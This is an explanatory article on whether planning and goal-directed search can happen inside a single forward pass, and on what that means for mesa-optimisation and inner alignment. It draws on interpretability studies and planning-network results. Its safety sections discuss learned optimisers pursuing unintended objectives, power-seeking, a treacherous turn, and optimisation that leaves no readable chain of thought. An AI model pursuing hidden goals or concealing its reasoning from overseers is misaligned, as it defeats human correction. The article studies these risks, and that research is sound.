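# Goal-directed cognition within a single forward pass of a neural network, and what it implies for inner optimisation

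## What a forward pass is and why the question arises

A forward pass is one run of a neural network from its input to its output. A chess network can turn a board position into a move in one forward pass. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, performs one pass for every word or fragment of a word that it produces. In most current networks, a pass goes through a fixed sequence of stages and never returns to an earlier one. A planner, by contrast, usually considers an action, works out what would follow, goes back to try another, and stops when one seems good enough. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety therefore disagree about whether planning, search or the pursuit of a goal can happen inside a single pass, or only when a network runs many times and takes its own output as input.

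The disagreement matters for safety mostly because of inner optimisation, the possibility that training produces a network that itself optimises for something, perhaps not what its developers intended. If a network can do this within a single forward pass, it can do so without writing out any reasoning that people could read.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Training sets its constants, called weights, using a procedure such as gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error in the network's outputs and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. The weights stay fixed after training. The activations are the formula's intermediate results for a particular input, so they change with the input.

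The formula is arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one below. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) works through a small network with one input number, two layers of four units each, and one output number. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by its own weight and replaces a negative result with zero. In the second layer, each unit multiplies those four results by its own weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The forward pass ends by computing the output as a weighted sum of the second layer's four results.

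The four units within a layer do not depend on one another, so a machine can compute them all at once. The upper layer cannot begin until the lower one has finished. Extra units therefore let a network do more computations in parallel, while extra layers let it do more in sequence. A network in which every result feeds only later stages is called a feedforward network.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a more elaborate kind of feedforward network. The model first splits its text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a 32-layer model that uses 4,096 numbers per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,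 2021).

Later work often describes the architecture as Elhage and colleagues do. Each token has a residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's vector. Every layer adds its results to this total. The stream carries each layer's results to all the layers above it but does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it out, so the stream works rather like scratch memory during the pass.

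Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

$$u_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{Attention}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = u_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}\big(u_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The MLP is a small feedforward network, much like the one above, that acts on each token separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. For token $i$, a head scores every token up to and including $i$ for relevance and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes information from those tokens' streams in those proportions and adds the mixture to the stream of token $i$. After the top layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a probability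 for every token in the vocabulary and draws the next token from these probabilities.

As the indices in the formula show, layer $l$ at token $i$ uses only the outputs of layer $l-1$ at tokens 1 to $i$. Much of the later argument depends on this restriction. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never from a higher layer to a lower one.

### Where one pass ends

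Suppose a model has processed a prompt of 500 tokens and now has to produce the next one. The prediction comes from the last token's stream, but attention at that token draws on the streams of the other 499. Software that runs language models usually keeps the relevant results from earlier tokens in memory (the key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them. So a pass on a late token can use work that the model did much earlier, including work that didn't affect the token immediately after it. In principle, a plan could form at the end of one line of a poem and affect the output a dozen tokens later.

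"Single pass" could therefore mean only the calculation at the last token, or everything that goes into producing one token, including cached results. The wider sense is the useful one here, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use it.

The cache gives a model much more information to work with, but it doesn't add layers to the chain of dependent steps. At layer 20, the last token can use what an earlier token had computed by layer 19, but it can't use what that token computed at layer 30 until layer 31. Any path through the network passes through each layer at most once, however many tokens it crosses.

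Unlike ordinary transformers, recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly and pass a state from each step to the next, so the chain of dependent steps grows with the number of repetitions. There is already a fairly strong claim that one such network plans internally. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and describes a mechanism that extends candidate paths forwards and backwards and prunes the ones that fail. The paper concludes that this network optimises internally for a goal. The result covers one network on one puzzle, and that network has the loop that an ordinary transformer lacks, so the feedforward case remains open.

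A transformer has another kind of loop when it writes, because each token it produces goes back in at the bottom layer as part of the input to the next pass. A language model can use this loop to propose a step, check it, and try again in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the chain of thought is the only way for information in a transformer to get from later layers back to earlier ones. This route is narrow, and people can read what passes along it, at least as long as the written words reflect the reasoning. Few would deny that a model can weigh alternatives while writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, but it is much harder to establish what happens between one token and the next.

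### Mesa-optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave the debate most of its vocabulary. It defines an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, which the system represents explicitly. The definition concerns a system's internal process, so behaviour alone cannot make something an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser because all the searching was done by the person who designed it.

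Training is an optimiser by this definition, since gradient descent searches through possible weights for those that do well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimiser and the training objective the base objective. Usually the network it finds will be a bundle of learned rules, but it could also find one that runs an optimisation process of its own. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart to "meta"), and the criterion by which it chooses among its possible outputs is its mesa-objective. The term describes the kind of algorithm that the network as a whole implements, not a separate agent inside it.

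Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, so the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing this gap the inner alignment problem. (Outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers actually want.) In their toy example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. A network of plain heuristics can also go wrong in a new setting, but a mesa-optimiser can stay competent and work out new routes on the spot in pursuit of the wrong objective.

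It is hard to see how a feedforward network could fit this definition. Textbooks present optimisation as a loop that generates a candidate, scores it, keeps the better one and repeats, and a feedforward network has no loop. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* makes this objection most forcefully. An ordinary network uses each weight once per pass, so to evaluate ten options in turn it would need ten copies of its evaluation procedure, stacked in sequence. Gradient descent would have to build each copy separately, which the essay argues is very unlikely. Transformers are a partial exception, because they apply each layer's weights at every token and so could run one procedure on several tokens in parallel, but the argument still holds for steps that have to follow one another.

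The essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* reaches a milder conclusion. It distinguishes mesa-optimisers that would fit inside one pass from those that could form across several linked passes, and suggests that powerful ones of the first kind would be "quite challenging" to implement in a pass of fixed length without recurrence or branching. The essay presents this as uncertain and allows that bigger networks or new architectures may change the picture. One reader objected that nobody really knows what architecture an optimiser requires and that the space of feedforward networks is very large. Hubinger and colleagues had listed recurrence and the ability to store intermediate results among the features that make mesa-optimisation more likely. They therefore thought it less likely in an architecture without these features, but did not rule it out.

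### A chess network with its search switched off

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successors combine a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. Given a position, the network ranks moves by how promising they are and estimates who is winning. The search plays out many continuations and runs the network on the positions it reaches. An engineer can turn the search off and play the network's top-ranked move. The program then chooses its move in one forward pass, with no hand-written look-ahead.

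In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that if a plain network could learn to play chess well in this way, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". Networks now play strong chess in one pass per move. Erik Jenner, who studied the network of the chess program Leela as a doctoral student at Berkeley, says in Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that either the network is extraordinarily good at judging moves by how they look, or it considers future moves internally. The first explanation may be plausible. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that a practised player's quick judgements often come from earlier, slower analysis. These judgements approximate the results of a search without carrying one out, and a network's heuristics might do the same.

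A chess network can choose the same move whether it uses heuristics or planning, so researchers can't tell which it uses just by watching it play. Where heuristics end and planning begins is also disputed. Still, a chess network's internals are convenient to study. The network receives the whole board at once, and Leela's transformer uses squares where a language model uses tokens, so there is no cache of earlier passes to complicate what "one pass" means. In a suitable puzzle, researchers also know exactly which future move to look for. Jenner warns that this makes chess an unusually clean case, and he suspects that planning in a language model, if there is any, would look quite different.

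### Looking inside: probes, ablation and activation patching

Three methods for examining activations recur throughout the research.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, such as the square where the player's move after next will land. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond represents nothing.

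Ablation means disabling part of a network, for example by setting one attention head's output to zero, and measuring how the network's output changes. Almost any damage can hurt performance, so the result means little until researchers compare it with the effect of equally large damage elsewhere in the network.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, such as a chess position and a slightly altered version of it, and copy the activations at one place in the network from one run into the other. If the network then chooses a different move, its output depended on the information in those activations. This gives causal evidence, which a probe cannot, but researchers still have to work out what the activations represent.

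### What would have to be true

The claim that a network pursues a goal within one forward pass rests on four premises, and each could be false even if the others seem well supported. First, a fixed stack of layers must be able to express the computation without a loop. Second, the stack must be deep enough for the steps that have to happen in sequence, because a search that is possible in theory may need more layers than any real model has. Third, gradient descent must find such a computation even though a large collection of heuristics might score nearly as well. Fourth, some actual network must contain it, which researchers can test with probes and interventions. Even then, a network that looks ahead may have no mesa-objective as "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines the term. Jenner's experiments, for example, test whether the network represents its future moves and uses them,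 but not whether it compares alternatives by any criterion.

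## Heuristics, look-ahead, search and goals told apart

People who argue about whether a network "plans" within one forward pass often mean different things by the word. A chess network might represent its own next few moves without comparing them with alternatives. Another might compare a dozen moves by how natural they look, without evaluating where they lead. Some writers would call both planning, and others neither. Experiments can settle more if researchers replace "planning" with several narrower conditions, each with its own test.

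### From learned rules to goals

A heuristic maps features of a situation to an action without representing the action's consequences. An example from chess is "give check when the enemy king has few squares to run to". This rule works because of what tends to happen after the check, even though the computation doesn't represent it. A network may combine thousands of such rules in subtle ways.

Look-ahead, Jenner's term in his interview with Filan, adds a representation of a future state or action that affects the present output. To tell it apart from a heuristic, researchers need to recover the future move from the activations with a probe and show that intervening on that represented move changes the present one in a way that makes sense. The probe isn't enough by itself, because a heuristic that recognises a familiar pattern often carries information about which moves usually follow.

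A plan contains the agent's own later actions, whereas look-ahead could stop at the opponent's next reply. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of actions, possibly abstract, that the agent intends to take. To test for one, they trained probes to read from the network's activations the direction in which a box would later move on each square. They then altered the activations just enough to make the probe predict a different direction. The network's later actions changed to match, which they consider conclusive evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it.

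This test is harder to apply to a chess network that keeps no memory between moves, because the network has to form any plan again from each new position. Researchers can still check whether later moves in a line the network represents affect its present move, but it is less clear what "intends to take" would mean.

Search requires more than one candidate, so to demonstrate it a researcher would have to find representations of several alternatives, find a score for each, and show that changing a score changes which alternative the network chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for this. They saw their network drop one route for a box and adopt another, but they never found two plans represented at the same time, or anything that would decide between them. Their behavioural evidence for search was better. Six extra steps of computation before the first move let the network solve an additional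 4.7% of levels, and the extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. They think the network probably searches, but they could not rule out a heuristic that takes several steps to compute.

A system can search without having a goal. A spelling corrector generates candidate words, ranks them by similarity to the typed string and returns the closest. Its ranking doesn't depend on what will happen after it returns the word. A goal-directed system picks an output because it represents that output as leading to a target outcome. An experiment can test for this by changing the represented target, keeping the situation fixed, and checking whether the choice shifts to an output that serves the new target.

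A system can be goal-directed without searching, so these conditions do not form a strict hierarchy. For example, a navigation formula could use a destination and a wind forecast to predict the drift and compute the right heading directly. The heading would change with the destination, but the formula would never compare alternative headings.

The terms also change meaning within a single research group. The 2024 Sokoban paper defines search as comparing plans by their predicted outcomes, which includes part of what it takes to have a goal. The slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, define a plan as a sequence of actions from a start state to a goal state, so the goal is already part of the definition of a plan. The slides also treat search and optimisation as the same thing.

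### Two meanings of planning in the Carlsmith exchange

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues that capable AI systems with the wrong objectives would plausibly have reason to seek power over people. His summary, reproduced in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, applies the argument to systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith also published reviews of his draft, including ones by Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo. The comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* contain one of the more careful discussions of what planning in a feedforward network would amount to.

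Carlsmith remarked that a feedforward network with fixed weights could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip or design part of a particle collider. Garfinkel disagreed, using AlphaGo as an example. He argued that the program simulates the consequences of different moves and uses them to decide only when its tree search is running. He accepted that a well-trained network without search might play as well as a person, but he thought the underlying cognition would still be different.

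Garfinkel's main reason was that planners can improve a decision without learning anything new in the ordinary sense. A chess player may see an obvious move, then find a better one by playing out imagined games in her head. Giving AlphaGo's tree search more time can likewise improve its move. The network alone can't use extra time this way, because its weights already fix its answer to a position. He allowed that, on a looser conception, one pass might carry out computations roughly equivalent to a tree search. But planning tends to involve many sequential steps, and eight layers didn't seem to him nearly enough for a meaningful amount of it; he thought a network would need "a really huge number of layers".

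Kokotajlo replied that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would end up simulating moves because the simplest high-scoring circuit would do so. That is a prediction about training and does not change the definition. One commenter agreed that eight layers were too few and pointed out that people ponder for seconds or minutes at something like 100 sequential steps per second, so ten seconds of thought would take about a thousand steps. Another commenter doubted that the necessary number was huge, arguing that much of the benefit of a search comes from the first few positions examined and that engineers can repeat layers. The same commenter cited a finding, attributed to Jones, which suggests that a network can absorb the results of tree search for a reasonable amount of compute.

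These replies weaken Garfinkel's point about depth, and large language models have far more than eight layers anyway. The replies are less effective against his view of what planning is. Repeating layers gives the network a loop that an ordinary transformer lacks. And a network that can absorb the results of a search with little computation can play well, as Garfinkel had granted, but it might do so without simulating anything.

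Carlsmith then named the two conceptions. In "Joe-planning", the agent runs something like a simulation, which at least partly determines the output in the right way. In "Ben-planning", the agent runs something like a simulation, and its overall policy ends up different and better as a result. To tell them apart, he suggested giving an agent the same input twice and checking whether it could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time. Most people would pass, since someone who worked on a problem yesterday usually has a head start today, but an agent can be a Joe-planner without passing.

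The second label doesn't quite fit Garfinkel's view, however. AlphaGo with its tree search was his model of a planner. If the program discards its tree after each game, it will search the same position from scratch the next time and do no better, so it fails the test for Ben-planning. What it does have is the dial. Carlsmith himself regarded the dial as largely a separate matter, because either kind of planner might have an adjustable search depth or lack one. So the exchange really involves three properties: whether simulations affect the output, whether longer simulation improves it, and whether having simulated makes the agent better later on. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers can have only the first. (A language model's later passes can reuse cached results from earlier ones, which gives it a limited form of later benefit within the same text.)

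Carlsmith cares about the weaker notion because of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire power, since power helps with most goals. He finds the argument most convincing when a system runs simulations that let it detect and respond to these reasons. This does not require lasting self-improvement. In his example, none of the earlier Joe-planning models seek power. Developers then train a new one that can run more sophisticated simulations. On some inputs, these simulations show that seeking power is advantageous, and the model seeks it. He agrees that Ben-planning brings additional danger, because a system could then change its policy without new data.

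His example seems to need more than the definition of Joe-planning requires, though. A network that simulates one likely continuation and plays its first move would satisfy the definition, at least if "in the right way" is read loosely. But it would discover the advantages of power only if the continuation it simulated happened to include seeking power, and if it had some way of registering the result as good. The argument needs goal-directed choice over options that training did not already favour. That takes much more than representing the next move, though it doesn't take a full tree search.

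### Optimising on the spot or in advance

Beren Millidge, in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, divides the field by when the optimising happens. A direct optimiser works out its answer afresh for each situation. If $U(s,a)$ scores action $a$ in situation $s$, it computes

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s,a).$$

Tree search is the standard example, since the program builds the tree while it decides on a single move. Amortised optimisation starts from a collection of situations $s_i$ with good answers $a_i$, and training fits a function $f_\phi$ to them:

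$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far the function's answer is from the good one. For a new situation the system simply evaluates $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. Training is expensive, but each answer afterwards costs only one forward pass, so the cost spreads over all the later uses, as when a business amortises a purchase.

Even with unlimited computing power, an amortised optimiser reaches only the best estimate of the solutions that its training data allows, while a direct optimiser finds the best solution. A tree search needs only the rules of chess and a great deal of computation, but an amortised player has to be trained on millions of games. Millidge thinks this difference matters for safety because, given enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised system's behaviour in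 a new situation depends on how well its mapping generalises, and he expects it to stay closer to its past behaviour.

Real systems often mix direct and amortised optimisation, as AlphaGo does. People act largely on habit in familiar situations but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy for it. DragonGod's summary, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

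One reader of that summary objected that a direct optimiser sounded almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser as the 2019 paper defines it. The objection is mostly right, since both terms describe a system that uses an objective to select outputs while it runs. But a mesa-optimiser has to come out of training, whereas programmers can write a direct optimiser by hand, as they did with AlphaGo's tree search. Millidge's main contribution is a good account of the alternative, a system that performs as if it had optimised because the optimising took place earlier.

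The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation can mislead when applied to a single forward pass, because calling a network amortised does not rule out that it searches internally. Training fits a mapping from inputs to outputs, so every trained network that answers in one pass is amortised when viewed from outside. Millidge himself notes that for some problems, the best way to produce the right answer may be to solve the problem directly, and training might then build a direct optimiser within the amortised function.

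### Steering without searching

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thinks the definition by Hubinger and colleagues is too narrow. It covers what he calls selection, in which a process tries options, gets feedback on each and then outputs one. Such a process can examine a bad option along the way without losing anything. The definition leaves out control, as in a heat-seeking missile, which follows only one path. Every adjustment affects where the missile can go next, and the alternatives are only things it might have done.

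Guided missiles are an awkward case for the 2019 definition. A missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target and calculate its course from a formula, though Demski isn't sure that real ones work like this. Such a missile represents an objective and works out how to reach it, but it is not an optimiser under that definition because it doesn't compare courses. A chess program is a controller with selection inside it, since each move it plays counts and it chooses each one by examining many possible moves. Demski suspects that systems become "agent-like" before they reach that stage.

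His later terms for the learned versions are mesa-search and mesa-control. A mesa-searcher compares options internally, while a mesa-controller steers towards some result without doing so. The objection that feedforward networks lack a loop applies only to mesa-search, because a controller's loop can run through the world. The network receives an observation and produces an action in one pass, and the action changes what it observes in the next. Mesa-control should therefore be easy to get from a feedforward network, but the pursuit of the result then extends over many passes, each of which may be only a reflex that contains no goal.

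A controller could still do serious harm. Demski thinks it might be badly misaligned, but that it would not explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident of this.

The boundary between search and control is also blurry. An efficient search has to decide which option to examine next, and since each examination takes time, that decision is itself a control problem. A comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* suggests that, conversely, one could build a fairly good approximation to search from parts that only do control. A researcher who examined such a network part by part might find no search in it. Demski ends up wondering whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing one. Hubinger and colleagues write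 in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to evaluate whether a given model is one.

### Hard cases

The definitions agree about AlphaGo with its tree search running. Most other cases divide them.

| Case | Compares options by a represented objective (2019 definition) | Simulations affect the output (Joe-planning) | More time improves the choice | Steers towards a result (control) |
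|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that steers by formula | No | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sphex wasp of the anecdote | No | No | No | Yes, if undisturbed |
| Lookup table of perfect chess moves | No | No | No | Yes |
| Grandmaster with one second | Probably not | Perhaps | Yes, on a longer clock | Yes |
| Network distilled from tree search | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes |

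The last column has a yes in every row because control, as Demski describes it, depends on what a system achieves, not on how it works inside. Control is reasonable to care about, but a researcher can't use it to determine what happens within a pass.

A thermostat looks goal-directed if the only test is whether changing the target changes the behaviour, since turning the dial from 18 to 22 degrees switches the heating on. But the thermostat has no representation of what heating does. If someone rewired the system so that the "heat" signal ran the air conditioning, the thermostat would keep sending that signal as the room got colder. A system that chose its action for the predicted effect would change its signal once it had the information about the new wiring. Experiments meant to show goal-directed choice should therefore vary the predicted consequences as well as the target.

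In an anecdote philosophers often repeat, a digger wasp called the sphex drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull it inside. If someone moves the cricket a little way off during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she will repeat this many times. Real wasps may be more flexible. Carlsmith uses "sphex-ish" for heuristics of this kind and points out that training could produce ones that happen to favour power-seeking actions. Unusual situations are a good way to expose such heuristics, but they don't reliably distinguish them from planning, because a planner with a poor model of the world will also fail there and a good heuristic may still work.

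A table listing the best move for every legal chess position would be far too large to build, but it would play exactly as a perfect search does, so no game against it could reveal the difference. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* notes that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, which comes close to a real example. Under the 2019 definition, the table, like a bottle cap, is not an optimiser, because whoever filled it in did all the searching. Anyone who judges goals by behaviour alone would still have to credit it with the goal of winning. The table and the search program differ when the objective changes, because the program can play to lose by reversing its criterion, while someone would have to fill in the whole table again.

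*Clarifying mesa-optimization* illustrates quick judgements with a grandmaster who has one second to move. She probably relies on what remains of searches she once did slowly, rather than running an elaborate tree search. In a familiar position, she may already know the best play for the next five moves and can skip that part of the tree. According to the essay, mesa-optimisation in current networks is probably a similar messy stack of heuristics with fragments of search in it, and the search-like part will probably grow gradually as models improve.

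The essay claims that current transformers already do some mesa-optimisation, yet it also says that the grandmaster is not optimising at that moment. The 2019 definition supports only the second claim. The grandmaster's judgements are amortised, although she may also foresee a continuation or two, which would count as Joe-planning if it affected her move. Under a loose definition, as the essay also shows, attention could count as search because it scores many tokens and favours a few, and every transformer would then be an optimiser. The essay therefore focuses less on whether a network "truly" optimises than on whether it can form long-term plans that end in harm.

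Distillation produces the hardest case to classify. Engineers run a tree search on many positions and train a network to reproduce the moves the search picks. The search finds those moves by comparing alternatives. The network may have condensed the results into heuristics, much as the grandmaster has, or it may have learned a shorter search of its own because that reproduces the moves well. Strong play is consistent with both. To count the network as a mesa-optimiser, researchers would have to find candidate moves inside it, find how it scores them, and change its choice by changing a score. To count it as Joe-planning, they would only need to find one simulated continuation that affects the move.

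## How a search can be computed without a loop

A search program repeats a step until it finds a good answer, but a feedforward network cannot go back and repeat anything. Programmers can remove a loop if they know in advance how many times it will run. They write the step out that many times, and each copy starts from the result of the one before. They call this unrolling the loop. In a network, each copy becomes a layer or a small group of layers, so ten rounds of search take ten times as many layers as one.

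An unrolled search always runs the same number of rounds, so it can't run longer when a problem is hard. On easy problems some rounds are unnecessary, which does no harm as long as an extra round doesn't change a finished answer.

### Scoring options side by side

A search also loops over its candidates and scores them one after another. This loop is easier to remove, because one candidate's score usually doesn't depend on another's. A network with ten sets of units can score ten candidates in the same layers. Scoring more candidates then increases the network's width, the number of units in each layer, but not its depth.

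This weakens the objection that a network would need ten stacked copies of its evaluation procedure. The copies can sit side by side, and they may not need separate weights. A convolutional network, often used for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in a grid, and a transformer likewise reuses its weights at every token.

The network then has to pick the best score. It can do this with ReLU, the operation of replacing a negative number with zero:

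$$\max(a,b) = a + \text{ReLU}(b-a).$$

If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 5, the second term adds 2, so the result is 5. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3, the difference is negative, so the second term is zero and the result is still 5. With more than two options, a network can compare scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, reducing eight scores to four, then two, then one. Ten rounds are enough for about a thousand options.

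The short essay *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* describes this kind of construction as one way current networks could optimise internally. It also addresses the problem that the winning score alone doesn't identify the winning option. One solution is to put each option's label after the decimal point of its score. If scores are whole numbers, move 12 with a score of 7 can become 7.12, so the label stays with the score through every comparison.

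### Value iteration, one layer per round

Value iteration is a standard planning algorithm that uses all of these pieces. For every state $s$ that an agent could be in, it estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from there. It starts with an estimate of zero everywhere and improves all the estimates together in each round:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s') \,\big].$$

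Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state the action leads to. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent stands on square 2 of a corridor with five squares. It can step left or right, it gets a reward of 1 for entering square 5, and the run ends there. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The estimates develop as follows:

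| After round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, only square 4 gains a value, because it is the only square from which the agent can reach the reward in one step. The value then spreads one square per round and shrinks by a tenth each time. After two rounds, square 2 still has a value of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. In the third round, a step to the right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a step to the left scores 0, so the agent goes right.

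A feedforward network can do this with one layer per round. At each square, a step to the left has score $L$ and a step to the right has score $R$. Both scores depend only on the reward and the neighbouring squares' values from the layer below. One unit computes $L$, another computes $\text{ReLU}(R-L)$, and the next layer adds the two to get the maximum. Three layers of two units per square are therefore enough to plan three steps ahead, and every square uses the same weights.

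If someone changes the input to put the reward on square 1, the network reverses its choice without any change to its weights. A step to the left now scores 1, while a step to the right scores 0.81 because the agent would have to turn back. The network is goal-directed because it chooses moves by what they lead to. It only compares neighbouring moves, using values that summarise everything that could follow. It never writes out a route, so a researcher who looked inside it for a list of candidate plans wouldn't find one.

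### What width costs

Value iteration stores a value for every possible state. A five-state corridor needs five values and a maze of 100 by 100 cells needs at most 10,000, but chess has far more positions than any network has units. A chess network would have to be limited to positions reachable from the current one, and their number grows quickly. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 900 ways to play the next move by each player, 810,000 ways to play the next two moves each, and 729 million ways to play the next three. Leela's transformer has 64 streams, one per square, so to cover two moves by each player, each stream would have to hold an average of more than 12,000 lines at once.

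A program with a loop can avoid most of this work. Once it has found a strong reply to a bad move, it needn't examine the other replies. With the best possible ordering of moves, this pruning leaves only 1,799 of the 810,000 lines to examine. A network that scores all the lines at once can't use the result for one line to skip another.

Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*. Their network predicts the outcome of every action from every state it reaches. Looking $K$ steps ahead takes $K$ layers of their planning module, but with $|A|$ possible actions the computation grows as $|A|^K$, which they call prohibitive for deep look-ahead.

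### Networks built to plan

Engineers have shown that planning can fit within a single forward pass by building several networks that do it. These networks differ in how much of the computation the engineers designed and how much the networks learned in training.

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) turned the algorithm from the corridor example into a network that finds paths on maps. Each round consists of a convolution, which scores every action at every cell, and a maximum over the actions. The researchers chose the grid on which the network plans, limited the effect of each move to neighbouring cells, and set the number of rounds in proportion to the size of the map. They also made the last stage read only the scores at the agent's own cell. From examples of optimal moves, the network learned the weights for the effects of moves and a mapping from the picture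 of the map to rewards. The researchers didn't specify what an obstacle was, but the learned reward map was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else.

Tamar and colleagues compared the planning network with two ordinary convolutional networks on maps that none of them had seen. On 8-by-8 maps, the planning network reached the goal 99.6% of the time and the others about 97 to 98%. On 28-by-28 maps, it reached the goal 97% of the time, while the others fell to 74.2% and 76.6%. The ordinary networks weren't much worse at predicting individual moves, and one of them was slightly better on the largest maps. But the planning network's mistakes mostly came at places where they mattered less, while the ordinary networks learned the easy parts of a route and more often failed to complete it.

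The rounds of a value iteration network all share the same weights, so the network can be described as a loop or, equally well, as a convolutional network whose layers have identical weights, as in *Value Propagation Networks* (2018). Tamar and colleagues tested whether the sharing is essential by giving each round separate weights. On 16-by-16 maps, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. A plain stack of separate layers can therefore implement the planner too, though it needs more data to learn it. That stack still had a layout designed for value iteration, so the test doesn't show whether training would build anything similar in a network without one.

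The number of layers in such a network limits how long its plans can be. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the original design failed on every 35-by-35 maze that needed more than 60 steps. They attributed these failures to its limited depth and to its representing each move as having the same effect everywhere, so that a wall could only appear as a bad reward. Their version uses the map to work out the effect of each move at each cell. To make very deep networks trainable, they applied the training signal for short mazes directly to shallower layers as well as to the last one. Their 5,000-layer network could plan 1,800 steps ahead in a 100-by-100 maze.

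*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced networks that build a tree of predicted states, so they can search when a problem doesn't come with a map. TreeQN turns the current screen of a video game into a vector, then predicts a new vector and a reward for each possible action. It repeats this from each new vector, down to a fixed depth, and passes the estimated values back up the tree to score the first actions. With four actions and a depth of three, the tree ends in 64 predicted states. The researchers fixed the tree's shape and the rule for combining values. Training determined how actions change the vectors, what rewards and values the network predicts, and what the vectors represent.

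Farquhar and colleagues found that TreeQN beat a similar network without a tree on a box-pushing puzzle and on most of the Atari games they tried. But when they inspected the trees, the agents often hadn't taken the actions on the highest-scoring branch. Training the imagined states to match the real ones didn't improve performance. The tree evidently helped the network score its next action, but its branches often weren't plans in the ordinary sense, so having a planner's architecture doesn't guarantee that a network uses it to plan.

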